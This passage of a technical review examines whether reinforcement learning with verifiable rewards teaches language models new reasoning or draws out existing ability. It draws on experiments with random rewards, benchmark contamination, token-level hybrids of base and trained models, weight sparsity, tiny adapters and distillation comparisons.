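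To rule out memorisation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards on arithmetic expressions generated from random numbers and operations. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, beyond what the researchers took to be the base model's limit. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. They conclude that memorisation explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. But the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways too. A long expression whose answer is 8586.00036544592 needs precise calculation at every step, and better formatting or a switch to Python may help less there than on a competition problem.

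Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the network. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong-label rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole became less so. In Llama, both became less predictable. The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time. This recovered much of the trained model's accuracy at layers 18 to 20, but far less at layer 21. They could also raise or lower performance on the contaminated benchmarks by scaling the activity of particular neurons in this region.

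This is good evidence that training changed how the model produces these answers, but weaker evidence that the model is now recalling them. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this would also include questions it solved through better formatting or more use of Python. On LiveMathBench, where they expected no leakage, the model improved on the same few questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute this small gain to formatting and existing abilities. They also found the contamination pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

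### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards sometimes work even on tests the model hasn't seen, which suggests that memorisation isn't the only cause. The paper tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. The tests included Operation puzzles from KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on outside knowledge; SynLogic, a set of generated logic puzzles; and BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks. Neither model could complete a truncated puzzle from KOR-Bench.

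| Model and test | Before training | True rewards | Random rewards | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
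| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6% | 49.1% | 32.1% | 34.4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that random rewards and single examples work when a model is already good at the task, as measured by its pass@k, and fail when it isn't. The Operation results support this, since Llama gained from random rewards there but not in mathematics. It is therefore hard to explain all the gains by a peculiarity of Qwen or by leaked tests.

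Their division into familiar and unfamiliar tasks is rather loose, however. They count Qwen as strong on Operation, where it started at 27.2%, but weak on BBH, where it started at 45.2%. Qwen's score on SynLogic, supposedly an unfamiliar task, also rose by 8.7 points with random rewards.

Training that only penalized wrong attempts followed a similar pattern. It brought Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500 but left it at 1.5% on SynLogic, where training only on correct attempts brought it to 24.8%. Penalizing mistakes seems to help mainly when the model already produces good alternatives often.

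### Random rewards as a probe of capability

If the effect of random rewards depends on what a model has already learned, researchers can use that effect to measure what it has learned. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. They tested each version on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

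In their best-controlled experiment, Mao and colleagues compared a version of the model from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the more specialised stage that follows. They trained both versions on the same stored rollouts with the same coin-flip rewards. They ran 16 pairs of training runs on rollouts from the earlier version and 16 on rollouts from the later one.

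| Rollouts from | Version trained | Score before | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of rollouts, so the difference must lie in the model itself. This counts against an explanation from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which disputes the clipping account. As Mao and colleagues summarise it, a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce, so training on those rewards harms it less. This can't explain why two models respond differently to identical rollouts and rewards. Clipping might explain the difference, since it acts on each model's own probabilities.

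In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither case included a problem to solve, so the instruction alone must have prompted behaviour that the random updates could strengthen.

The best runs make the effect look more reliable than it is. Picking the best of 16 runs requires an answer key, and the average gains are much smaller. When the later version trained on its own fresh rollouts, it gained 26.8 points on average, but only because four of the eight runs improved sharply. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just be learning to produce answers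 it could already give more reliably. They didn't measure pass@k, which could help to check this.

### Models with known pretraining data

Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's pretraining data, so outsiders can't trace the source of its tendency to write Python. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models. They used general mathematical text and three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are in two styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in words. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K problems with true rewards, mostly using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

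A model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Its accuracy when voting over 64 samples also rose by about 5 points, but its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end.

Training usually moved models to the format in which they were most accurate, even if another format was more common. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but training moved it to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on that format instead and its accuracy fell, although its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. Even true rewards can therefore amplify the less accurate format. Models with a billion parameters mostly wrote their solutions in words.

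The improvement came only partly from choosing a format. A model that had seen only TinyGSM had no other format to drop, yet it also got better with training. Models trained on GSM8K also improved on harder tests, so some of their gains carried over to other problems.

### Which evidence these results weaken

Given these results, a higher score for a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, AMC or the 2024 AIME is not reliable evidence of better reasoning unless it is compared with the score from random rewards or a well-chosen prompt. Such evidence is common, and several studies discussed earlier depend partly on it, including those of test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL and one-example training on other model families, most of those models gained nothing.

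Contamination also weakens some evidence for the opposing view. If a Qwen base model has memorised MATH-500, it may catch up with its trained version over 256 attempts partly by recalling answers. Minerva is a safer test because the Qwen models could complete the text of hardly any of its problems. Yue and colleagues found one of the base model's clearest leads on Minerva.

True rewards may still teach a model something that random rewards don't, since two kinds of training can produce similar gains for different reasons. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, both true and random rewards at first made the model use Python more often, but with true rewards its use then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems postdate the models' training data, true rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5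 points. The last pretraining version of OLMo-2 in Mao and colleagues' study gained 79.5 points from true rewards and 4.3 from random ones.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with wrong rewards that supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all were correct. It learned nothing when half were reversed. Correct answers still earn a reward more often than wrong ones when 40% are reversed, but not when 50% are.

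True rewards provide information that random rewards can't, but they may only help a model find solutions it already produces. Qwen2.5-7B solved 1.5% of SynLogic puzzles before training, so some right answers probably appeared among its early rollouts. Rewards based on an answer key can make those answers common, whereas random rewards favor them no more than wrong answers.

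## Which tokens, behaviours and weights reinforcement learning changes

If true rewards add something that random rewards can't, it must be somewhere in the trained model. Researchers have looked for it by comparing models' token choices, behaviours and weights before and after RLVR. Most of the differences are small. Many researchers take this as a sign that RLVR draws out what models already know, but changing a few tokens can redirect a whole solution.

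### Replacing 4% of the tokens

After power sampling failed to match GRPO in their experiments, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version write solutions together, one token at a time.

1. **Read.** Both models read the text so far and compute probabilities for the next token.
2. **Compare.** The program compares the two models' most likely tokens.
3. **Choose.** If these are the same, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program uses the trained model's most likely token.
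4. **Continue.** Both models go on from the extended text.

On 120 AIME problems with 16 attempts each, pass@1 was 10.0% for the base model, 18.4% for this hybrid and 19.3% for the trained model. The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but recovered about 90% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

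The hybrid's solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 replacements per solution. The base model continues from text that includes all the earlier replacements. The replacements also made the solutions about twice as long as the base model's own.

One problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 pairs. The base model could find both families but failed all 16 attempts, twice adding the counts to get 118. In one hybrid solution, the base model's most likely token after this sum would have started a new section. The trained model's token was "Wait", and the text continued with the question of whether any pair belonged to both families. The base model then wrote most of the check, found that (0, 0) had been counted twice, and gave the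 correct answer of 117.

Most replacements are less meaningful than that one. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements from 38 successful solutions to problems the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% swapped ordinary words, such as "maybe" for "perhaps", and 12% changed the mathematical typesetting. Only 2.6% involved opening words, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re-".

### The opening word and "Wait"

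All 1,920 hybrid solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from this opening, from the later replacements, and from words like "Wait".

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own most likely token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
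| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

Forcing the first word recovered 35% of the gain with no further input from the trained model. That figure is imprecise, because forcing "Alright, I" recovered only 17%, and the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. Some of the effect may come from correcting the format. In 43% of the hybrid solutions, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which looks like a leftover from the chat format rather than the start of a solution.

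The later replacements added 5.2 percentage points to the effect of the opening. Using the most likely token instead of a random sample might have helped by itself, so Zhang and colleagues also tried the base model's most likely token at the same positions. This added only 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the later gain therefore came from the trained model's specific tokens.

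The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but inserting the word into the base model's solutions by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of training. Inserting it whenever the base model began a new section just after a formula cut pass@1 by more than half. Inserting it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens reduced accuracy to 6.3%. All 282 solutions with six or more of these insertions were wrong, though some may already have been going badly before the later insertions. Pausing seems to help only where there is something to check, and these rules didn't identify those places.

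Questioning a faulty step does not always lead to a correct answer. One hybrid solution to the AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola assumed without justification that the diagonals lay along the axes. The trained model's "Wait" was followed by a question about whether this was justified, but the solution kept the assumption and gave a wrong answer. The base model, the hybrid and the trained model all failed this problem in all 16 attempts.

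### More coverage than either model

With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is just short of significant. The pattern was the same with the larger Qwen3-8B, where the hybrid solved 72.5%, the trained model 66.8% and the base model 68.3%.

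The hybrid's solutions were more varied than the trained model's, with 9.7 different openings in 16 attempts, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. Mixing the two models' complete solutions didn't have the same benefit. When Zhang and colleagues drew 92% of solutions from the trained model and the rest from the base model, pass@1 matched the hybrid's but pass@256 was lower, at 61.5%. The trained model's choices can therefore help without reducing the variety of solutions as much as training did. Coverage curves like those of Yue and colleagues, in which base models overtake trained ones, don't measure how useful the trained model's individual choices are.

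Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that RLVR created solutions the base model lacked, because the hybrid generates text differently from either model and no finite number of attempts reveals everything a model could write. They also don't claim that lost variety caused the trained model's lower coverage. They draw no conclusion from eight problems that the hybrid had solved and both models had failed 16 times. They had picked those problems because the hybrid succeeded, and its accuracy on them fell from 9.4% to 3.6% when they drew 256 samples. The comparison also doesn't use equal compute, since the hybrid runs both models for every token.

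### Undoing the trained model's choices

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had earlier run a similar test in both directions. They compared the models' whole distributions over the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions p and q with average m, this is

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

which is zero when the two are identical and at most log 2, or about 0.69. Wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, they took the token from the other model. The forward test put the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, and the reverse test put the base model's tokens into the trained model's.

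The experiments used two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B: SimpleRL, trained with GRPO, and the stronger DAPO-32B. The last two columns give the average number of tokens per solution needed to reach the other model's accuracy.

| Trained model and test | Base accuracy | Trained accuracy | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 25.5% | 38 (3.9%) | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | 12.7% | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
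| DAPO-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 44.8% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO-32B, AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 32.0% | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain didn't depend on any single token. The first few swaps had a measurable effect even when one model wrote everything after them.

The reverse test is harder to interpret. The base model's tokens were mostly sensible, and a human reader would often have found them interchangeable with the ones they replaced. Accuracy may have collapsed partly because the trained model performs poorly when continuing text it wouldn't have generated. If so, the test measures the effect of unfamiliar text as well as the loss of what training added.

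Where the divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80% of the time for DAPO-32B and more than 90% for SimpleRL. The base model had given a probability below 1% to only about 5% of DAPO-32B's first choices and almost none of SimpleRL's. Meng and colleagues describe this as selection rather than invention, but add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter, since DAPO-32B, the stronger model, made more of them.

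Another experiment used the divergence to try to improve training. Giving extra weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three competition benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving extra weight to those changing least raised it to 44.9%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the most-changed tokens are the ones worth training on.

### Behaviours that base models already have

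*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) identified four behaviours that expert humans share with strong language models: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that behaviours such as checking and backtracking already exist in base models, while Venhoff and colleagues cite it for the hypothesis that training adds new abilities. Both readings are possible because a base model can occasionally show a behaviour without using it well enough to solve problems.

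Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids in which the trained model determines when to steer its base model towards a behaviour. To identify the behaviours, they averaged the trained model's internal activations over each sentence of its reasoning and fitted a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They limited the autoencoder to between 5 and 15 patterns for each model, then used a language model to label each pattern based on the sentences that activated it most.

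They then trained a steering vector for each pattern, which is a list of numbers added to the base model's activations partway through the network. They trained the vectors to make the base model predict the trained model's next token at positions where the two disagreed. The base model writes a solution alone while the two models agree on the next token. When they disagree, the program finds the trained model's most active pattern and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The trained model therefore supplies only one of at most 15 categories, or about four bits, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' hybrid it supplies the token itself.

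The average recovery of 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones hides wide differences.

| Base model | Training | MATH-500 before | Steered | After training | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
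| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most informative, because the trained models share a base model and reached similar scores. Steering reproduced much more of the gain from reinforcement learning than of the gain from distillation. But for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on MATH-500 and a second set of MATH problems. The 76% average depends a good deal on smaller models and on the easier GSM8K.

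Both the choice of behaviour and its timing mattered. In tests on two models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while choosing a category at random recovered 20% to 28%. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its base model. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made both models worse.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation changes the behaviours themselves, but poor recovery could also mean that their method failed to find the right vectors. Zhang and colleagues' results complicate the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, because the base model's uncertainty already indicates where most of the changes fall. In comparisons between one of the 10% of positions that training changed most and a random position from the rest, the base model was more uncertain at the first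 about 95% of the time. Deciding what to write at those positions was harder than locating them. DAPO-32B also changed some tokens that its base model had been confident about, so not every change could be located from uncertainty.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Some of these models were trained on human preferences rather than checkable answers, but the RLVR models showed the same pattern. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and 86% of its weights stayed the same.

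Reinforcement learning changed 14% of R1-Zero's 671 billion weights, which is still about 94 billion weights. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and the change to each matrix had almost the highest possible rank, so it wasn't confined to a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the beginning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. In the mathematics run, the new model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, against 69.8% for the model from the first run, and the two models' weights were nearly identical. This shows that the other weights didn't need to change, but finding out which ones to freeze required a full training run. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance.

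Much of this sparsity may come from rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few digits of precision. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size disappears in rounding. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008, which would take a typical optimiser about 80 steps in the same direction at the learning rate of one millionth that Zhang and colleagues used. The paper also cites a finding that the sparsity vanishes when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

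*The Path Not Taken* (2025) partly defends the original result. It argues that rounding makes the sparsity more visible, but that reinforcement learning also tends to avoid the weights that matter most to the main directions of each pretrained matrix. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that more weights change as training continues, and that the updates of different RL-trained models point in different directions, unlike those of fine-tuned models. Two runs can therefore change the same weights in different ways. The percentage of unchanged weights thus depends on number format, learning rate and length of training, and is weak evidence about whether a model learned a new skill.

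### Training 13 numbers

Limiting in advance how much of a model can change is a stronger test than counting the changes afterwards. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept a model's original weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train only an adapter, an add-on that adjusts the model, with 13 parameters (26 bytes). This brought a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K.

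The rules of arithmetic, or a list of which word to write in which situation, would not fit into 26 bytes, so almost everything the model needed to reach 91% must already have been in its weights. The improvement was also smaller than the final score suggests, since in Venhoff and colleagues' tests Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% on GSM8K before training.

On harder benchmarks, including the AIME, AMC and MATH-500, Morris and colleagues recovered 90% of the improvement while training 1,000 times fewer parameters. This is a much looser limit, because that many parameters can still hold a lot of information. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. That fits the idea that fine-tuning also teaches a model to imitate details of the written solutions that are irrelevant to getting the answer right.

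### Heads and features that appear during training

Some parts of a network seem to become active only after training. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, estimated which attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, contributed to a model's output on reasoning problems. They counted a head as emergent if it contributed after training but not before. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation activated many new heads, and most of those that appeared during fine-tuning stayed active. GRPO activated few, and these became active and inactive as the reward rose and fell.

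The evidence that these heads improve reasoning is mixed, and a model may not need all of them to reason. Switching off the emergent heads lowered a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME from 26.6% to 16.6%, or three fewer problems. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching them off raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues also changed the strength, in the base model, of heads that had emerged during GRPO. Strengthening them raised the base model's MATH score from 56% to 60%, but halving their strength raised it to 63%.

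*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the most direct claim that RLVR builds something new. The study used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to follow Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through GRPO training on the MATH problems. It scored each feature by how much more active it was on words associated with reasoning than on other text. The scores of thirteen features started near zero and rose steadily over 29 checkpoints. One of these features responds to the phrase that introduces the final answer, another to the start of a step such as "Identify the condition", a third to "we can write" before a new equation, and a fourth to words such as "test" and "using". The paper concludes that RLVR built these behaviours from scratch.

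The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers fitted the autoencoder to the final trained model, so its features describe patterns that this model uses. With thousands of features, some scores would probably rise by chance. A feature that is equally active on reasoning words and other text also scores about zero, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the feature was inactive. A model trained on mathematics could surely write "we can write" before RLVR. The features may well show that the model came to use these phrases more consistently or in a different way.

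New features also don't always improve results. Training only on problems that the base model couldn't solve in eight attempts produced 35 features that other training sets didn't, whereas training on problems of medium difficulty produced four. But the medium problems raised the model's average score on five benchmarks from 30.9% to 38.1%, while the hard ones raised it only to 31.9%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the hard problems lowered the average slightly.

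### Whether choosing the right token is itself a skill

The case for elicitation is that the base model already ranks the trained model's choices highly, writes 90% or more of a successful hybrid solution and carries out a check once something triggers it. But solving a hard problem consists largely of choosing among plausible next steps, so a model can get much better at it by learning to choose well, even if it gains no new options. In the same way, a chess player who always had the best move among three candidates but picked one at random would become much stronger by learning to pick the right one.

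Small differences at individual tokens also multiply over a long solution. SimpleRL's gain on the 2024 AIME took 38 token replacements per solution. If the base model gave each of those tokens a probability of one third, it would choose all 38 in fewer than one in a billion billion attempts. But most of those exact choices can't be necessary, because the base model solved these problems in 8% of attempts without help.

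The 13-number result limits how much of the model's ability to choose tokens can come from training, at least on easy problems. An adapter that small can't store which token belongs where, so the base model must already compute most of what separates a good choice from a bad one, and training only has to increase the influence of that information. Nobody has shown this on the AIME with such a small adapter. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict where the trained model would differ on AIME problems, using only the base model's probabilities, and ran power sampling at just those positions. Pass@1 was 9.8%, no better than the base model's.

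## Comparisons with retraining on outside solutions and with larger training runs

The adapter with 13 numbers suggests how little RLVR needs to add on easy problems. Researchers also need to compare RLVR with training that teaches a model something from outside. Fine-tuning on someone else's solutions and more pretraining can both add knowledge, so they serve as controls.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another about once in a million. Elicitation can make the model solve the first reliably but will leave the second out of reach. A teacher's solutions to similar problems may contain the missing method and help with both. With 256 attempts, the base model is already almost certain to solve the first problem, so only the teacher's solutions can raise pass@256. The comparison is imperfect because outside solutions can also elicit what the model already knows.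 A gain that disappears at 256 attempts was probably elicitation, whoever wrote the solutions. New knowledge is one possible explanation for a gain that remains.

### Distillation and RLVR from the same base model

Yue and colleagues, who found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions at large k, also tested a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns, while RLVR stays within the base model's limits.

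That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The distilled model had learned from about 800,000 responses by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, while the RLVR-trained model, Oat-Zero-7B, had received feedback only on whether its own attempts were correct. The two models therefore differed in training method, teacher and amount of data. DeepSeek-R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the patterns that the distilled model copied may have come from RLVR on a larger model.

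Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate a teacher's way of reasoning from its knowledge. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 256 times and dropped the problems it never solved. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, then wrote solutions to the rest, and they fine-tuned the small model on up to four correct solutions per problem. The small model had already solved each of these problems at least once, so they reasoned that the solutions could teach it a style of reasoning but no new knowledge.

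This "reasoning-only" model scored 68% on MATH-500 with one attempt, compared with 60% for its base model. With more attempts the base model caught up, as it does with models trained with RLVR. DeepSeek's own distilled version of the same base model kept its lead. On the 2025 AIME, the DeepSeek model solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%) within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 17 (56.7%) and did no better with 512.

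Results on the hardest MATH-500 questions were similarly split. The base model solved 18 of them between one and four times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's model failed every attempt on only 2 of these, and the reasoning-only model on 7. After RLVR, the model failed every attempt on about one in six such questions. The RLVR figure may be mostly chance, because an unchanged model that solves a question in 2 of 256 attempts has a 13% chance of failing all of another 256.

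Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises coverage only when it brings new knowledge. In the later conference version, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues call this a conjecture, which suits the evidence better. The reasoning-only model trained on at most 30,000 solutions, about a twenty-seventh as many as DeepSeek used, and had a different teacher. The filter also doesn't guarantee that the teacher's solutions contain no new knowledge. If the student once solved a counting problem by listing every case, and the teacher solves it with a theorem, the theorem may well be new to the student. The experiment does show that copying a strong reasoner isn't enough by itself to raise coverage.

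### Changing only who wrote the solutions

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used the same method to fine-tune the base model in two separate runs, each on up to eight correct solutions per MATH training problem. The base model wrote the solutions for one run, making it roughly one round of STaR. An RLVR-trained version of the same model wrote them for the other.

| Model | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
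|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base model, fine-tuned on its own solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Base model, fine-tuned on the RLVR model's solutions | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| RLVR-trained model | 80.9% | 74.8% |

Fine-tuning on the RLVR model's solutions reproduced nearly all of RLVR's gain on new problems, while fine-tuning on the base model's solutions produced almost none of it. Some correct solutions are evidently more useful for training than others, and checking only the final answer doesn't identify the useful ones.

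The experiment doesn't establish Kim and colleagues' inference that RLVR created good solutions that the base model's output distribution had lacked. Both models solved about 97% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so RLVR didn't extend coverage. The base model may already have produced solutions like the RLVR model's, but so rarely that a handful of correct samples would mostly miss them. RLVR could then have made them common over many small updates. It is unclear what made the RLVR model's solutions better. They weren't noticeably longer than the base model's, and they contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

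### Fine-tuning and DAPO on the same problems

Wu and colleagues compared training on outside solutions with RLVR in a better matched test. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem set, DeepMath-103K, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm related to GRPO. The last three columns show how many problems each model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

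| Benchmark (problems) | Fine-tuning, one attempt | DAPO, one attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Fine-tuning, 256 attempts | DAPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7% | 16.7% | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| AMC (40) | 60.0% | 62.5% | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 78.2% | 85.0% | 482 | 495 | 476 |
| Minerva (272) | 36.0% | 40.8% | 172 | 182 | 150 |
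| OlympiadBench (675) | – | – | 528 | 552 | 492 |

DAPO reduced the total on four of the six benchmarks, and fine-tuning reduced it on none. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts it scored 55.2%, compared with 66.9%. Fine-tuning overtook DAPO at about 16 attempts on both Minerva and MATH-500.

DAPO's losses are too large to be due to chance. On OlympiadBench it gained 25 problems and lost 61, and on Minerva it gained 12 and lost 34. The evidence that fine-tuning added coverage is good on OlympiadBench, where it gained 49 problems and lost 25, but weaker on Minerva, where it gained 28 and lost 18. The two AIME tests are too small to show much. The Minerva results deserve extra weight because contamination is less of a concern there.

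This test rules out differences in the base model and the problem set as explanations for distillation's advantage. But the two copies didn't get the same information, because only the fine-tuned one was given whole solutions, probably from a stronger model. So the result shows that training could increase the starting model's coverage, and that this run of DAPO didn't produce that gain. A reinforcement learning method that explored more widely might have achieved some of it without a teacher.

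### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Several projects have changed models substantially by fine-tuning them on about a thousand examples, a number that should do little if outside solutions mainly add knowledge. In 2023, the LIMA project fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses, and it became a capable assistant. The LIMA paper argued that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style of response to use. In 2025, the LIMO and s1 projects applied the same idea to mathematics, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 and 1,000 examples respectively. Both resulting models solved at least half of the 2024 AIME problems.

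A thousand solutions can't cover competition mathematics, so most of the mathematics these models used must already have been in their weights. Donoway and colleagues expect this kind of quick gain when an ability is latent.

The usual objection is that both the examples and the starting models were unusual. A Google reasoning model wrote the s1 solutions, so they reflected the habits of a model that had already learned to reason at length. The starting model had also seen a great deal of worked mathematics. LIMO tested the second part of this objection by fine-tuning an older model of the same size, from the Qwen1.5 series, on the same examples, and the older model did far worse on the AIME. This supports the idea that small datasets draw out what a model learned in pretraining, and it also means the result won't carry over to a model with weaker pretraining. GPT-2's failure to start the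 STaR loop is consistent with this.

Even a small dataset may teach a model something new, however. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews several cases from before the reasoning models. One is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. The fine-tuning took about 0.01% as much computation as pretraining. Increasing the number of demonstrations eightfold improved the model more than increasing its size from 13 to 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 presumably had no practice with that browser, so the demonstrations taught it a new procedure, though one built from reading and writing skills it already had.

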